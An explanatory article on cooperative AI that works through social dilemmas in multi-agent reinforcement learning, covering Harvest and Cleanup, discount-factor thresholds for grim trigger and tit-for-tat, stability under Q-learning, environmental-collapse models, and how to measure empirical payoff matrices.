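# Cooperative AI and Self-Interested Agents That Ignore Future Rewards

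## How short-sighted self-interest defeats cooperation

Harvest is a computer game that AI researchers use to study how learning agents treat a shared resource. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, had five agents pick apples in a field, each apple worth one point to whoever picked it. New apples grow only near remaining apples, and they grow faster where more remain. An agent that strips a patch scores many points quickly, but the patch then stays bare until the game restarts. If all five pick as fast as they can, the field soon empties and each agent finishes with fewer points than if they had all picked more slowly.

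Cooperative AI is the study of how to avoid outcomes like this in AI systems. Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out a research agenda under that name in 2020. *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's overall aim as improving the cooperative capabilities of advanced AI systems by prescribing how agents should act and learn to act. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) divides the field into team problems and mixed-motive problems. In team problems, all agents receive one common reward, and the difficulty is telling whose action earned it. In mixed-motive problems, such as Harvest, each agent has its own reward. This makes learning easier for the individual, but agents that each pursue their own reward well can still get stuck in an outcome that is bad for all of them.

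### Reward, return and the discount factor

An agent of this kind acts in steps. At each step it observes some part of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is just a number. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given what the agent observes. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the return, the discounted sum of rewards over time:

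return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1. When γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

Small differences in γ have large effects over long delays. A reward of 10 that arrives 20 steps from now adds 10 × γ²⁰ to the return, which is about 0.00001 at γ = 0.5, 1.2 at γ = 0.9, and 8.2 at γ = 0.99. If each agent can have one apple now or ten apples in 20 steps, the agent with γ = 0.5 takes the one apple, the agent with γ = 0.9 only slightly prefers to wait, and the agent with γ = 0.99 strongly prefers to wait.

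A low discount factor γ makes an agent short-sighted. An agent with a high γ can also be short-sighted if its training episodes end before the damage arrives, or if it fails at temporal credit assignment, which means learning which earlier action caused a later reward or loss. For example, an apple shortage 200 steps away lowers the return of an agent with γ = 0.99, but the agent may never connect the shortage with the apples it picked at the start. Hughes and colleagues call temporal credit assignment high-variance and error-prone, in animals as well as in algorithms.

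The distinction matters for interpreting the experiments because most of them set γ high. When agents with γ = 0.96 or 0.99 ruin a field, the discount factor is probably not the cause. It is easier to give language-model agents a low discount factor, since an experimenter can simply state one. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tried values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, and found that most models cooperated less when the value was lower.

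### From the prisoner's dilemma to Markov games

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the conflict between private and common interest. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* describes a version in which the police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies against the other, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two years. Testifying takes a year off a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does, so two suspects who reason this way both testify and serve two years each, when they would have served one if both had stayed silent.

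Game theorists write the four possible payoffs as T (the temptation to defect against a cooperator), R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection) and S (the sucker's payoff, for cooperating with a defector). If each year in prison counts as a reward of −1, the payoffs in the story are T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3. *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond* (Mu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the general ordering as T > R > P > S. This ordering creates two separate motives to defect: greed, because an agent gains by exploiting a cooperator (T > R), and fear, because an agent that expects defection protects itself by defecting too (P > S). Social dilemmas in general need only one of the two.

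The donation game is a simpler form of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that cooperates loses c and gives the other agent b, where b is larger than c. Defecting changes neither agent's reward. The table shows what the agent choosing the row receives, with numbers for b = 2 and c = 1.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c = 1 | −c = −1 |
| Defect | b = 2 | 0 |

Subtracting 2 from every entry gives exactly the suspects' payoffs, so the prison story is a donation game in which staying silent adds one year to a suspect's own sentence and takes two years off the other's. Writing it this way reduces the temptation to defect to one quantity, because a defecting agent always saves c, and the harm falls entirely on the other agent.

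When the prisoner's dilemma is played only once, patience makes no difference because there are no future rewards to consider. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that mutual defection is then the only outcome in which each learning agent is making its best reply to the other. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two agents play repeatedly and can respond to past moves, so defecting now may reduce an agent's later rewards. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the discount factor then determines whether cooperation can be an equilibrium.

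In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are the same in every round, but in Harvest, how much an agent can earn later depends on which apples all the agents picked earlier. A Markov game can model this. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each agent. Both the rewards and the next state depend on the current state and all the agents' actions. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is the special case with a single state. In the grid games discussed here, the agents also see only part of the state, such as the squares around them.

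Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argue that cooperation in such games is a property of whole policies rather than of single actions, and is often a matter of degree. They also argue that an agent has to learn how to cooperate while it learns whether to. Either cooperating or defecting may be harder to learn. Defecting is easier in their game Wolfpack, where cooperating requires two agents to coordinate a hunt. In their game Gathering, cooperating is easier because agents only have to pick apples peacefully, while defecting takes skill at aiming a beam at a rival.

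### Intertemporal social dilemmas

Much of this research relies on a definition from Hughes and colleagues, who sort policies into cooperating and defecting ones and compare average payoffs as the number of cooperators in a group of N changes. A game is a social dilemma if it meets three conditions. First, members of an all-cooperator group earn more than members of an all-defector group. Second, they also earn more than a cooperator whom defectors exploit. Third, defectors earn more than cooperators either when cooperators are few (fear) or when they are many (greed).

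A social dilemma is *intertemporal* if defecting is also the best choice in the short term. More exactly, for any starting state and any behavior by the rest of the group, the policy with the highest return over the next k steps is a defecting policy for every sufficiently small k. This condition does not include the discount factor, so the short-term advantage of defecting is a feature of the game. Whether an agent has any reason not to defect depends on how it weighs rewards after step k.

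They built two such games, following an older division of social dilemmas into two types. In a public goods dilemma, an individual makes a personal sacrifice to provide something that everyone shares. In a commons dilemma, an individual benefits by depleting a shared resource.

Cleanup is the public goods game. Apples grow in a field, and a river some distance away supplies the water. At each step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40 per cent of the surface. Apple growth falls linearly as waste builds up, and stops at that limit. Each game starts with the river at the limit, so no agent gets any reward until one leaves the field to clean. Cleaning itself brings no reward, so each agent does best by staying in the field while others clean, but if all five do this, no apples grow.

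Harvest is the commons game. The chance that an apple grows back on an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it: 0.05 per step with three or more, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. Thinning a dense patch therefore does little harm to regrowth, but the last few apples are worth far more if left to help others grow back. Once the last apple in a patch is taken, none grow back there until the game resets after 1,000 steps. Cooperating in Harvest means leaving apples unpicked, whereas in Cleanup it means doing a separate job. In both games, agents can also fine each other, which takes 1 from the reward of the agent that fines and 50 from its target's.

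Nobody can write down the cooperative policy for games as complicated as Harvest and Cleanup, so Hughes and colleagues had to test by experiment whether the games were dilemmas. They changed the rules for some agents, for instance by barring them from picking in sparse areas of Harvest or removing their ability to clean in Cleanup, and then compared the rewards of the resulting cooperators and defectors. The results confirmed that both games were dilemmas. Ordinary self-interested learners failed to find good outcomes in either game. As a remedy, Hughes and colleagues proposed giving agents an added dislike of unequal rewards, which worked differently in the two games.

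### Ignoring one's own future and ignoring other agents

An empty field can have two causes. The agents may give too little weight to the apples they would have picked later, or they may weigh those correctly but give no weight to the apples others would have picked. These causes are easy to confuse because the agents' visible behaviour is the same.

An example can separate the effects of short-sightedness and self-interest. Suppose picking a particular apple now is worth 1 but prevents four apples from growing 20 steps later. An agent alone in the field loses all four apples, because it would have picked them itself. If five agents share the field equally, each loses an average of 0.8 of an apple.

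| Discount factor | Future loss to a lone agent | Future loss to one of five agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 3.27 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 |

The agent picks an apple whenever its own loss is less than the one apple it gains. When it is alone, it picks at γ = 0.9 but holds back at γ = 0.99, so patience solves the problem. When it is one of five agents, it picks in every row, including the last, where it does not discount the future at all. The group then loses four apples to gain one, but the agent still picks because its own share of the loss is only 0.8 apples, and the other agents bear the remaining 3.2.

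Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, state the general rule from economics that agents keep taking from a shared resource as long as each agent's gain from one more unit exceeds its share of the resulting loss. An agent that recognizes this problem cannot escape it by taking less, because the others will take what it leaves.

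Their experiments, on an earlier version of the apple game, show the same split in trained agents. The default discount factor was 0.99. A single agent on a small map, where even random movement sometimes strips the field, learned a nearly optimal policy of sustainable picking. A group on a larger map did well for about 900 episodes, until its members became good at finding apples. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random, and the field was bare about halfway through each episode. The maps differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the designers laid out the larger map so that one agent alone could not empty it, which makes it hard to attribute the collapse to anything except the number of agents.

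The group did recover later, although no agent ever came to value another's apples. Agents in this version could hit each other with a beam that removed the target from play for 25 steps, and once they learned to use it, fewer agents were picking at any one time. With the beam disabled, the agents often went on exhausting the field.

Patience leads to cooperation when enough of the damage from defecting falls on the agent that defects. Barfuss and colleagues simulated two purely self-interested agents in an environment that can collapse. Each defection raised the risk of collapse, which would hurt both agents heavily for a long time. The agents always learned to defect with discount factors below 0.7 and always learned to cooperate with discount factors above 0.85.

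Valuing future rewards can also make matters worse, because a far-sighted selfish agent is better at planning, including planning aggression. In Gathering, hitting the rival with the beam earns no immediate reward, but it leaves the attacker alone with the apples for a while. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a *higher* discount factor attacked more readily, except when apples were so plentiful that attacking was pointless. They found the same pattern in Wolfpack.

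### Why several naive learners settle on defection

There remain cases in which cooperation would pay each agent, on its own account and at its own discount factor, and the agents still do not find it. Much of the explanation lies in how they learn. A naive learner is an agent that improves its own return while treating the other agents' policies as fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write its update for two agents as

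θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two policies, V₁ is agent 1's expected return, δ is the step size, and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to θ₁ only. In words: find the small change in one's own policy that raises one's own return fastest, given what the other agent is doing at present, and make it. The other agent is doing the same, so each one's calculation is slightly out of date by the time it acts. Du and colleagues list this among the basic difficulties of the field: every agent's improvement reaches the others as a change in their environment.

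Foerster and colleagues ran pairs of naive learners on the iterated prisoner's dilemma with the suspects' payoffs and γ = 0.96, which is patient enough for reciprocal cooperation to pay both agents. Over 50 training runs the pairs averaged −1.98 per step. Mutual defection gives −2 and mutual cooperation −1. (Their own method, which takes the other agent's next update into account, came much closer to −1.)

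Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, work out why the selfish step points downhill. They study the repeated donation game with agents that react only to the other's last move. Each agent cooperates with probability p if the other has just cooperated and with probability q if it has just defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly the agent reciprocates. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two agents' long-run rates of cooperation. Then

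x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁, and agent 1's payoff per round is b·x₂ − c·x₁.

If agent 1 cooperates a little more, it loses c for each extra unit of cooperation, and agent 2's cooperation rises by r₂ in response, which is worth b·r₂ to agent 1. Cooperating more therefore benefits agent 1 only if r₂ is larger than c/b. With b = 2 and c = 1, agent 2's probability of cooperating must be more than 50 percentage points higher after cooperation than after defection. If these two probabilities, p and q, are random numbers between 0 and 1, only one agent in eight is that reciprocal. A naive learner that meets a typical untrained partner therefore learns to cooperate less, and so does the partner. Impatience plays no part in this result, since the payoffs are long-run averages with no discounting, but the agents don't take into account how their partners will change.

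In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations of 2,500 such learners, forgiveness (q) collapsed first, and the outcome then depended on how much reciprocity remained. When all agents learned at the same rate, too little remained and the whole population ended in permanent defection. When learning rates varied widely, the slow learners still had high reciprocity after the collapse. That was enough to make cooperation advantageous again, and the population moved to a forgiving form of tit-for-tat with nearly the best possible payoffs, even though the agents were just as selfish. Small random disturbances to the updates could also prevent permanent defection in a population of uniform learners, but an isolated pair with the same disturbances still ended in mutual defection.

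## Calculating how much patience cooperation needs

Foerster and colleagues trained naive learners on the iterated prisoner's dilemma at γ = 0.96. The learners ended in mutual defection, although cooperation in that game requires only γ = 0.5. That minimum comes from comparing an agent's return if it keeps cooperating with its return if it defects now and bears the consequences. The consequences depend on how the other agent reacts, so the minimum varies with that agent's strategy.

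### Grim trigger and tit-for-tat

An agent that plays grim trigger cooperates until the other agent defects once, and then defects forever. Suppose an agent faces a partner of this kind, with the payoffs T, R, P and S as before. If it always cooperates, it receives R in every round, so its return is

R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ)

If it defects now, it receives T once. From the next round on its partner defects, and the best reply to that is to defect as well, so it receives P in every later round:

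T + γP + γ²P + … = T + γP/(1 − γ)

Cooperating is at least as good when R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives R ≥ T − γ(T − P), and rearranging gives

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the common textbook payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. No other strategy can sustain full cooperation with less patience, because permanent defection is the harshest punishment one agent can impose on another in this game.

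Tit-for-tat is milder. An agent that plays it cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other agent did last. A partner that defects once can therefore repair the relationship by cooperating in the next round, while the tit-for-tat agent retaliates. The partner gets T and then S, where it would have got R twice. It has no reason to try this if R + γR ≥ T + γS, which means

γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

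With the same payoffs, tit-for-tat needs a γ of at least 2/3 to deter an agent from alternating between defection and cooperation. Deterring permanent defection requires only 1/2, so the threshold for tit-for-tat is 2/3. At γ = 0.6, for example, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 and permanent defection 6.5, so grim trigger would keep an agent cooperating. Tit-for-tat would not, because alternating against it is worth 7.8.

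### The chance of meeting again

The discount factor can represent the chance that the game continues rather than an attitude to time. *Strategically influencing an uncertain future* distinguishes delay discounting, where a reward counts for less because it comes later, from probability discounting, where it counts for less because it may not come at all. In a repeated game the two have the same effect. If two agents meet again after each round with probability γ, the chance that they play at least t more rounds is γᵗ, so their expected total reward equals the discounted sum. A threshold of 1/2 then means that the agents must play at least two rounds on average, and a threshold of 2/3 means at least three.

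When both kinds of discounting apply, the factors multiply. An agent that discounts by 0.9 per round and has a 0.7 chance of meeting its partner again behaves as if γ were 0.63, which is enough for grim trigger in the example but too low for tit-for-tat. A designer can therefore make cooperation easier by keeping the same pairs together for longer, without changing the agents.

The end must stay uncertain, however. If both agents know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Since both will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, nothing deters them from defecting in the second-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

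### The folk theorem

Game theorists knew in the 1950s that the grim-trigger argument extends far beyond the prisoner's dilemma, and they called the result the folk theorem because nobody had published it. An agent's minimax payoff is the most it can secure per round when the others try to keep its payoff as low as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma this is P, because an agent can always protect itself by defecting. The theorem states that if the game can produce a combination of average payoffs that gives every agent more than its minimax payoff, some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game yields those payoffs when γ is close enough to 1. The agents follow an agreed pattern of play, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold it to its minimax payoff from then on. For a sufficiently patient agent, the losses in all later rounds together outweigh any one-time gain from departing.

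Mutual cooperation meets the conditions, but so do many worse outcomes. Suppose that agent A defects every second round while agent B always cooperates, and that both switch to permanent defection if either breaks the pattern. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, A averages 4 per round and B averages 1.5, half of what B would get from mutual cooperation. A patient B still accepts this, because refusing would leave it with 1 per round. The arrangement is an equilibrium once γ exceeds about 0.84. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of γ.

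Patience thus makes cooperation possible but does not make it likely. A group of agents with γ = 0.99 can reach fair, exploitative or mutually destructive equilibria, and the theorem does not predict which.

### Which strategies survive learning

Learning agents might also drift away from a cooperative equilibrium after reaching it. Geng and colleagues worked out how large γ must be for several forms of cooperation to hold under two standard learning algorithms.

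A Q-learning agent keeps a table whose entries, Q(o, a), estimate the return from taking action a after observation o. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random. It then moves the entry for the action it took towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest entry for the next observation. An actor-critic agent instead stores its policy directly and uses separate value estimates to update it.

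The test for whether a strategy is stable assumes that every agent follows it. The next step is to calculate, for each observation and action, the return from taking that action once and following the strategy afterwards. The strategy is stable if, for every agent and after every observation, the action it prescribes has a strictly higher return than any other. If another action is better after even one observation, the agents cannot settle on the strategy.

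The criterion works because a strict advantage leaves a margin for error. As long as the errors in the tables are smaller than this margin, no agent changes its behavior. Each agent is then learning in a fixed environment, so its estimates converge. Geng and colleagues proved that the same criterion applies to actor-critic agents.

They first applied it to the repeated donation game, with cost c and benefit b, where each agent observes both actions from the previous round. They then added reputations, and after that an environment with a productive state A and a degraded state B. The table gives the conditions when exploration is rare.

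| Strategy | Stable if | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | always | any γ |
| Grim trigger: cooperate only after mutual cooperation | γ > c/b | γ > 1/3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift: cooperate if both agents did the same last time | γ > c/(b − c) | γ > 1/2 |
| Tit-for-tat | never | no γ |
| Cooperate with partners of good reputation, which an agent sees with probability q | γq > c/b | γ > 0.37 if q = 0.9 |
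| Cooperate in state A only (benefit b_A) | γ > c/b_A | γ > 1/3 if b_A = 3 |
| Cooperate in both states (benefits b_A and b_B) | γ > c/(b_A − b_B) | γ > 2/3 if b_A = 3, b_B = 1.5 |

In the donation game, T − R = c and T − P = b, so the threshold for grim trigger is the one derived above. Win-stay lose-shift needs more patience because its punishment lasts only one round. After one agent defects, both defect in the next round, and since they have then acted alike, both return to cooperation. Defecting therefore saves c now and loses γ(b − c) from the next round. If b is twice c, as in the payoff table of the previous section, no γ below 1 is enough to deter defection.

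### Why tit-for-tat fails and grim trigger is fragile

Tit-for-tat is never stable under the learning criterion, although the earlier calculation gave it a threshold of 2/3. That calculation covered only whether an agent should start defecting while both agents are cooperating. The learning criterion also covers whether an agent should retaliate after its partner defects, a situation Q-learning agents will face because exploration produces occasional defections.

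Against a tit-for-tat partner, cooperating now loses the agent c and gains it b in the next round, whatever happened before. If γb is greater than c, cooperating is the better choice even right after a defection, so the agent learns to cooperate unconditionally. If γb is less than c, it learns to defect unconditionally. No value of γ gives the agent a reason to both reward cooperation and punish defection. Unconditional cooperation is also unstable, because the other player can defect against an unconditional cooperator without being punished.

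This result seems to conflict with Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, in which a population settled on a forgiving form of tit-for-tat. The results differ because Wolfe and Plotkin's agents adjusted a whole strategy according to its long-run payoff, whereas a Q-learner judges each action separately. Geng and colleagues also simulated agents that chose among 100 complete strategies, each with one probability of cooperating after cooperation and another after defection. These agents moved from permanent defection to tit-for-tat, and then to a generous version that forgives about a quarter of defections. After that they cycled among several strategies while cooperation stayed close to 100 per cent.

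Grim trigger passes the test but works badly when agents make mistakes. At an exploration rate of 0.01, each agent takes the wrong action in 0.5 per cent of rounds, because half of its random choices match what it would have done anyway. One of the two agents makes a mistake about once every 100 rounds. Both then defect until they cooperate by accident in the same round, which takes 40,000 rounds on average. So the agents spend nearly all their time defecting, even though their strategy is formally cooperative.

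Too much patience can also undermine grim trigger. While both agents are defecting, an agent that deliberately cooperates loses c each round, but a single accidental cooperation by its partner is enough to restore mutual cooperation. A very patient agent values this enough to stop punishing, which removes the threat that sustained cooperation. With b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula of Geng and colleagues gives an upper limit on patience of γ = 0.995. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.97.

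Win-stay lose-shift has no upper limit, and it recovers from a single mistake within two rounds. Exploration raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 at ε = 0.1 in the same example, and no amount of patience is enough if ε exceeds about 0.23. In simulations with γ = 0.999, b = 5 and c = 1, agents that began by defecting after every observation learned to play win-stay lose-shift.

The agents could escape from defection only because their learning was noisy. Permanent defection also passes the stability test, and an agent that updated on exact averages would never leave it. Real updates use a limited batch of experience, and chance variation in the batch can shift the agent's estimates enough to make cooperation look better. This variation shrinks with the square root of the batch size. Geng and colleagues found that large batches kept agents defecting in the Stag Hunt, a one-shot game in which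 mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. More accurate learning can delay cooperation even when γ is well above the threshold.

### Reputations, shared environments and groups

The remaining conditions in the table follow from the same comparison between what defecting saves now and what it costs later. With reputations, an agent that defects saves c, and its next partner notices the bad reputation with probability q and withholds b. The expected loss is γqb, so poor information has exactly the same effect as impatience. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent needs γ > 0.67 if partners see its reputation half the time, and no γ suffices if they see it a third of the time or less. (Geng and colleagues assumed here that agents always defect against partners with bad reputations, so the agents only had to learn how to treat the good ones.)

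In the two-state game, mutual cooperation leads to the productive state A, and any defection leads to the degraded state B. If both agents cooperate in both states, one defection lowers each agent's benefit for one round, a loss of γ(b_A − b_B). Cooperation therefore needs less patience when the degraded state is worse. With b_A = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for γ is 2/3 when b_B = 1.5, and the strategy is unstable at any γ when b_B = 2.

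Unconditional cooperation can be stable here, although it never is in the ordinary repeated game. The agents do not have to watch or punish each other, because the loss from defecting comes from the environment. Cooperating only in state A requires less patience but resembles grim trigger, because after one slip neither agent acts to restore the productive state.

Larger groups are harder to hold together. In the group version, each of k agents can contribute c to a common pool, which the game multiplies by r_A in the productive state or r_B in the degraded one and divides equally. The chance of degradation equals the share of agents that defect, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. By contributing, an agent loses c but gets back r_A·c/k as its own share. It also reduces the risk of degradation by 1/k, which is worth γc(r_A − r_B)/k. Contributing in the productive state pays if

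k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

and full cooperation is stable under this condition provided that γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1, so that recovery is worth contributing to as well. With r_A = 3 and r_B = 1.5, a group of four needs γ > 2/3. For a group of five, the right-hand side can never exceed 4.5, so even perfectly patient agents would defect.

Larger groups can cooperate if the agents stop contributing once the environment has degraded, so that it never recovers. The limit then becomes k < r_A + γ(r_A − 1)/(1 − γ), which allows up to 20 agents at γ = 0.9 and grows without bound as γ approaches 1. But cooperation then depends on a threat as unforgiving as grim trigger, and a larger group has many more agents that might make the first mistake.

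### When the environment can collapse

In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), Barfuss, Donges and colleagues modelled actors who share an environment that can suffer a long-lasting collapse, with climate change in mind. In a *tragedy*, defecting is each actor's best choice whatever the others do. In a *coordination* problem, cooperating is best if the others cooperate, and defecting is best if they defect. In a *comedy*, cooperating is best whatever the others do. They found that if the collapse is severe and distant enough, greater concern for the future can turn a tragedy into a coordination problem and then into a comedy.

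*Dynamic Interactions*, a set of lecture notes by Barfuss, gives the equations for two agents. While the environment is prosperous, they play a public goods game with cost c and multiplier r. The chance of collapse in each round is the share of agents that defect times q_c, the collapse leverage. After a collapse, each agent receives a negative reward m per round until the environment recovers, which happens with probability p_r per round regardless of what the agents do. The agents respond only to the state of the environment and ignore each other's past behaviour, so they cannot reciprocate.

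In this example, r = 1.2, c = 1 and m = −2. Joint defection brings a 20 per cent risk of collapse per round (q_c = 0.2), and a collapse lasts 100 rounds on average (p_r = 0.01). Solving the equations gives three ranges.

| Discount factor | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.39 | defect | defect | tragedy |
| 0.39 to 0.56 | cooperate | defect | coordination |
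| above 0.56 | cooperate | cooperate | comedy |

The agents are equally selfish in all three rows. In the bottom row, each agent cooperates even with a partner that defects, because its own restraint halves the risk of a collapse that would hurt it for a long time. The simulated agents in the previous section, which switched from defecting to cooperating as γ rose, fit this pattern.

Patience matters most when the collapse is distant. If joint defection causes collapse immediately (q_c = 1), the damage comes soon enough for even an agent with γ = 0 to cooperate. No amount of patience is enough if the collapse is mild and brief. With m = −0.5 and a recovery time of two rounds, defecting against a cooperator is the better choice at every γ, although both agents would be better off if both cooperated.

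The shared environment can create a dilemma by itself. In *Ex*, an exercise that accompanies the lecture, Barfuss removes the public goods game, so that neither agent's choice affects the other's immediate reward. Each chooses between a high-yield action that risks collapse and a safer action that yields less. If the safe action yields half as much, q_c = 0.2 and a collapse lasts ten rounds on average, restraint is the best reply to restraint only when γ exceeds 0.976. At these values, restraint is never the best reply to an agent that takes the high-yield action, so the two agents can remain stuck in mutual over-use however patient they are.

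The number of actors matters even more than in Geng and colleagues' group game. The actors stand for cities, states or unions of states, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), and the more of them there are, the more severe the collapse must be before they act. *Caring for the future* shows that in large groups the critical impact grows in proportion to the number of actors and no longer depends on the multiplier r.

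One actor among N changes the risk of collapse by only q_c/N but bears nearly the whole cost c. If the example at γ = 0.9 is extended to larger groups, cooperation is the best reply to cooperation when m is below about −0.2 for two actors, and below about −53 for 100. Raising r from 1.2 to 3 only moves the threshold for 100 actors to −50. Increasing the benefits of cooperation therefore does little to encourage cooperation in a large group, unless each member also bears more of the damage or has more influence over it.

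In the collapse model, the actors survive and go on receiving m, so a worse collapse gives them more reason to cooperate. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) instead considers extinction, after which nobody receives anything. A higher risk of extinction makes later rewards less likely, just as a lower chance of meeting again does, so it weakens the incentive to invest in preventing extinction.

Even patient agents may not return to cooperation after a collapse. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) finds this in a variant of the collapse game where any defection triggers the collapse, although patient agents can sustain cooperation there without exploring. Exploration helps by making cooperation more frequent, which keeps the environment prosperous for longer and lets the agents experience the benefits. The same random actions ruin grim trigger,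 but they help here because the environment recovers by itself.

### Applying the thresholds to large neural networks

All these thresholds come from games with two actions, a handful of observations and known payoffs. In Harvest, nobody can read b and c directly from the game. The models also assume that the agents have the same payoffs, the same γ and usually the same learning rule.

The proof of stability also relies on the Q-table storing each observation separately, so that correcting one entry leaves the others unchanged. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so an update after one experience can change what the agent does in many others. The proof also requires agents to keep visiting every observation, but an agent that uses a large network will never encounter most of the situations it could face, including most of the betrayals that its strategy is supposed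 to deter.

Geng's and Barfuss's analyses both average out the randomness of learning. According to *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bergerot, Romanczuk and Barfuss, 2026), this is justified only if the noise is weak and the averaged dynamics have isolated stable points rather than cycles or more complicated patterns. Training a large network on small batches with a changing set of partners may meet neither condition.

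Even where the mathematics applies, it describes what happens near a cooperative outcome and does not show that agents will get there. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists two results that make this a lasting difficulty. First, no learning rule in which each agent adjusts its behaviour without knowing the others' rewards can guarantee convergence to an equilibrium in every game. Second, where there are several equilibria, noisy independent learners tend to select the one that is safer against an unpredictable partner, even if another would give everyone a higher reward. Geng and colleagues derived a condition of this type for the Stag Hunt, in which agents spend more of their time cooperating if R + S is greater than T + P. Learning noise therefore favours defection if S, the reward for cooperating with a partner who defects, is low enough.

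The grim-trigger threshold carries over to large networks better than the others because it compares returns and does not depend on how an agent learns. If agents play a repeated donation game and their effective γ, including the chance of meeting again, is below c/b, no form of reciprocity can make cooperation more rewarding than defection, whatever their architecture. If they cooperate anyway, there must be another reason, such as too little exploration to discover that defection earns more. A γ above c/b removes this obstacle, but others may still prevent cooperation.

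## Finding out why a group of agents fails to cooperate

A group of agents can strip a shared field bare for several reasons. The agents may discount future rewards too heavily, be unable to see who took too much, or fail to connect the shortage with their own picking. A remedy for one of these faults may do nothing for the others, and raising the discount factor γ can even make agents more aggressive, so it helps to find the cause before changing the design. A sensible order is to check first that the environment is a social dilemma, and then to change one thing at a time.

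### Measuring the payoffs of a two-agent game

The rules of the prisoner's dilemma set the payoffs, but in a grid game an experimenter has to measure them, which requires some agents that cooperate and some that defect. Leibo and colleagues obtained both kinds for Gathering by varying the training conditions. Agents learned to fire the beam rarely when apples grew back quickly and a rival was removed only briefly, so these agents served as cooperators. The defectors were agents that learned to fire often because they trained with scarce apples and a beam that removed rivals for a long time.

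They then drew pairs of agents from the two pools, had each pair play an episode, and recorded the rewards for that combination of cooperators and defectors. After enough episodes, the average rewards give estimates of R, S, T and P, which together form an *empirical payoff matrix*. Because aggressiveness is a matter of degree, the method uses two cut-offs. Agents that fire less than the lower cut-off count as cooperators, those that fire more than the higher one count as defectors, and the rest count as neither.

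The measured game is a social dilemma if it meets the three conditions given earlier and if 2R is also greater than T + S. The added condition excludes games in which two agents would do better by taking turns to exploit each other. Leibo and colleagues illustrate the three standard types with these payoffs:

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
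| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The right remedy depends on the type of dilemma. In a Stag Hunt, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate already does best by cooperating, so the agents only need a reason to expect cooperation from each other. In Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains by exploiting a partner it expects to cooperate, so the remedy has to make exploitation less rewarding.

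Most versions of Gathering that qualified as dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. They involve fear because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each sometimes has the apples to itself, whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does. Wolfpack produced all three types of dilemma, depending on the bonus for hunting together and how close the second wolf had to be to share it.

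### Schelling diagrams for larger groups

A payoff matrix for five agents would need 32 cells. Hughes and colleagues instead used a Schelling diagram, which has only two curves. One curve shows what an agent earns by cooperating, and the other shows what it earns by defecting, depending on how many other agents cooperate.

Suppose each of five agents can pay 1 into a pool, which the game triples and divides equally. Every payment then gives each agent 0.6, and the diagram contains these values:

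| Other agents that cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for cooperating | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Reward for defecting | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

If all five agents cooperate, each earns 2.0, and if all five defect, each earns 0. Yet in every column, an agent earns 0.4 more by defecting. The advantage in the left-hand column is called fear, and the one in the right-hand column is called greed.

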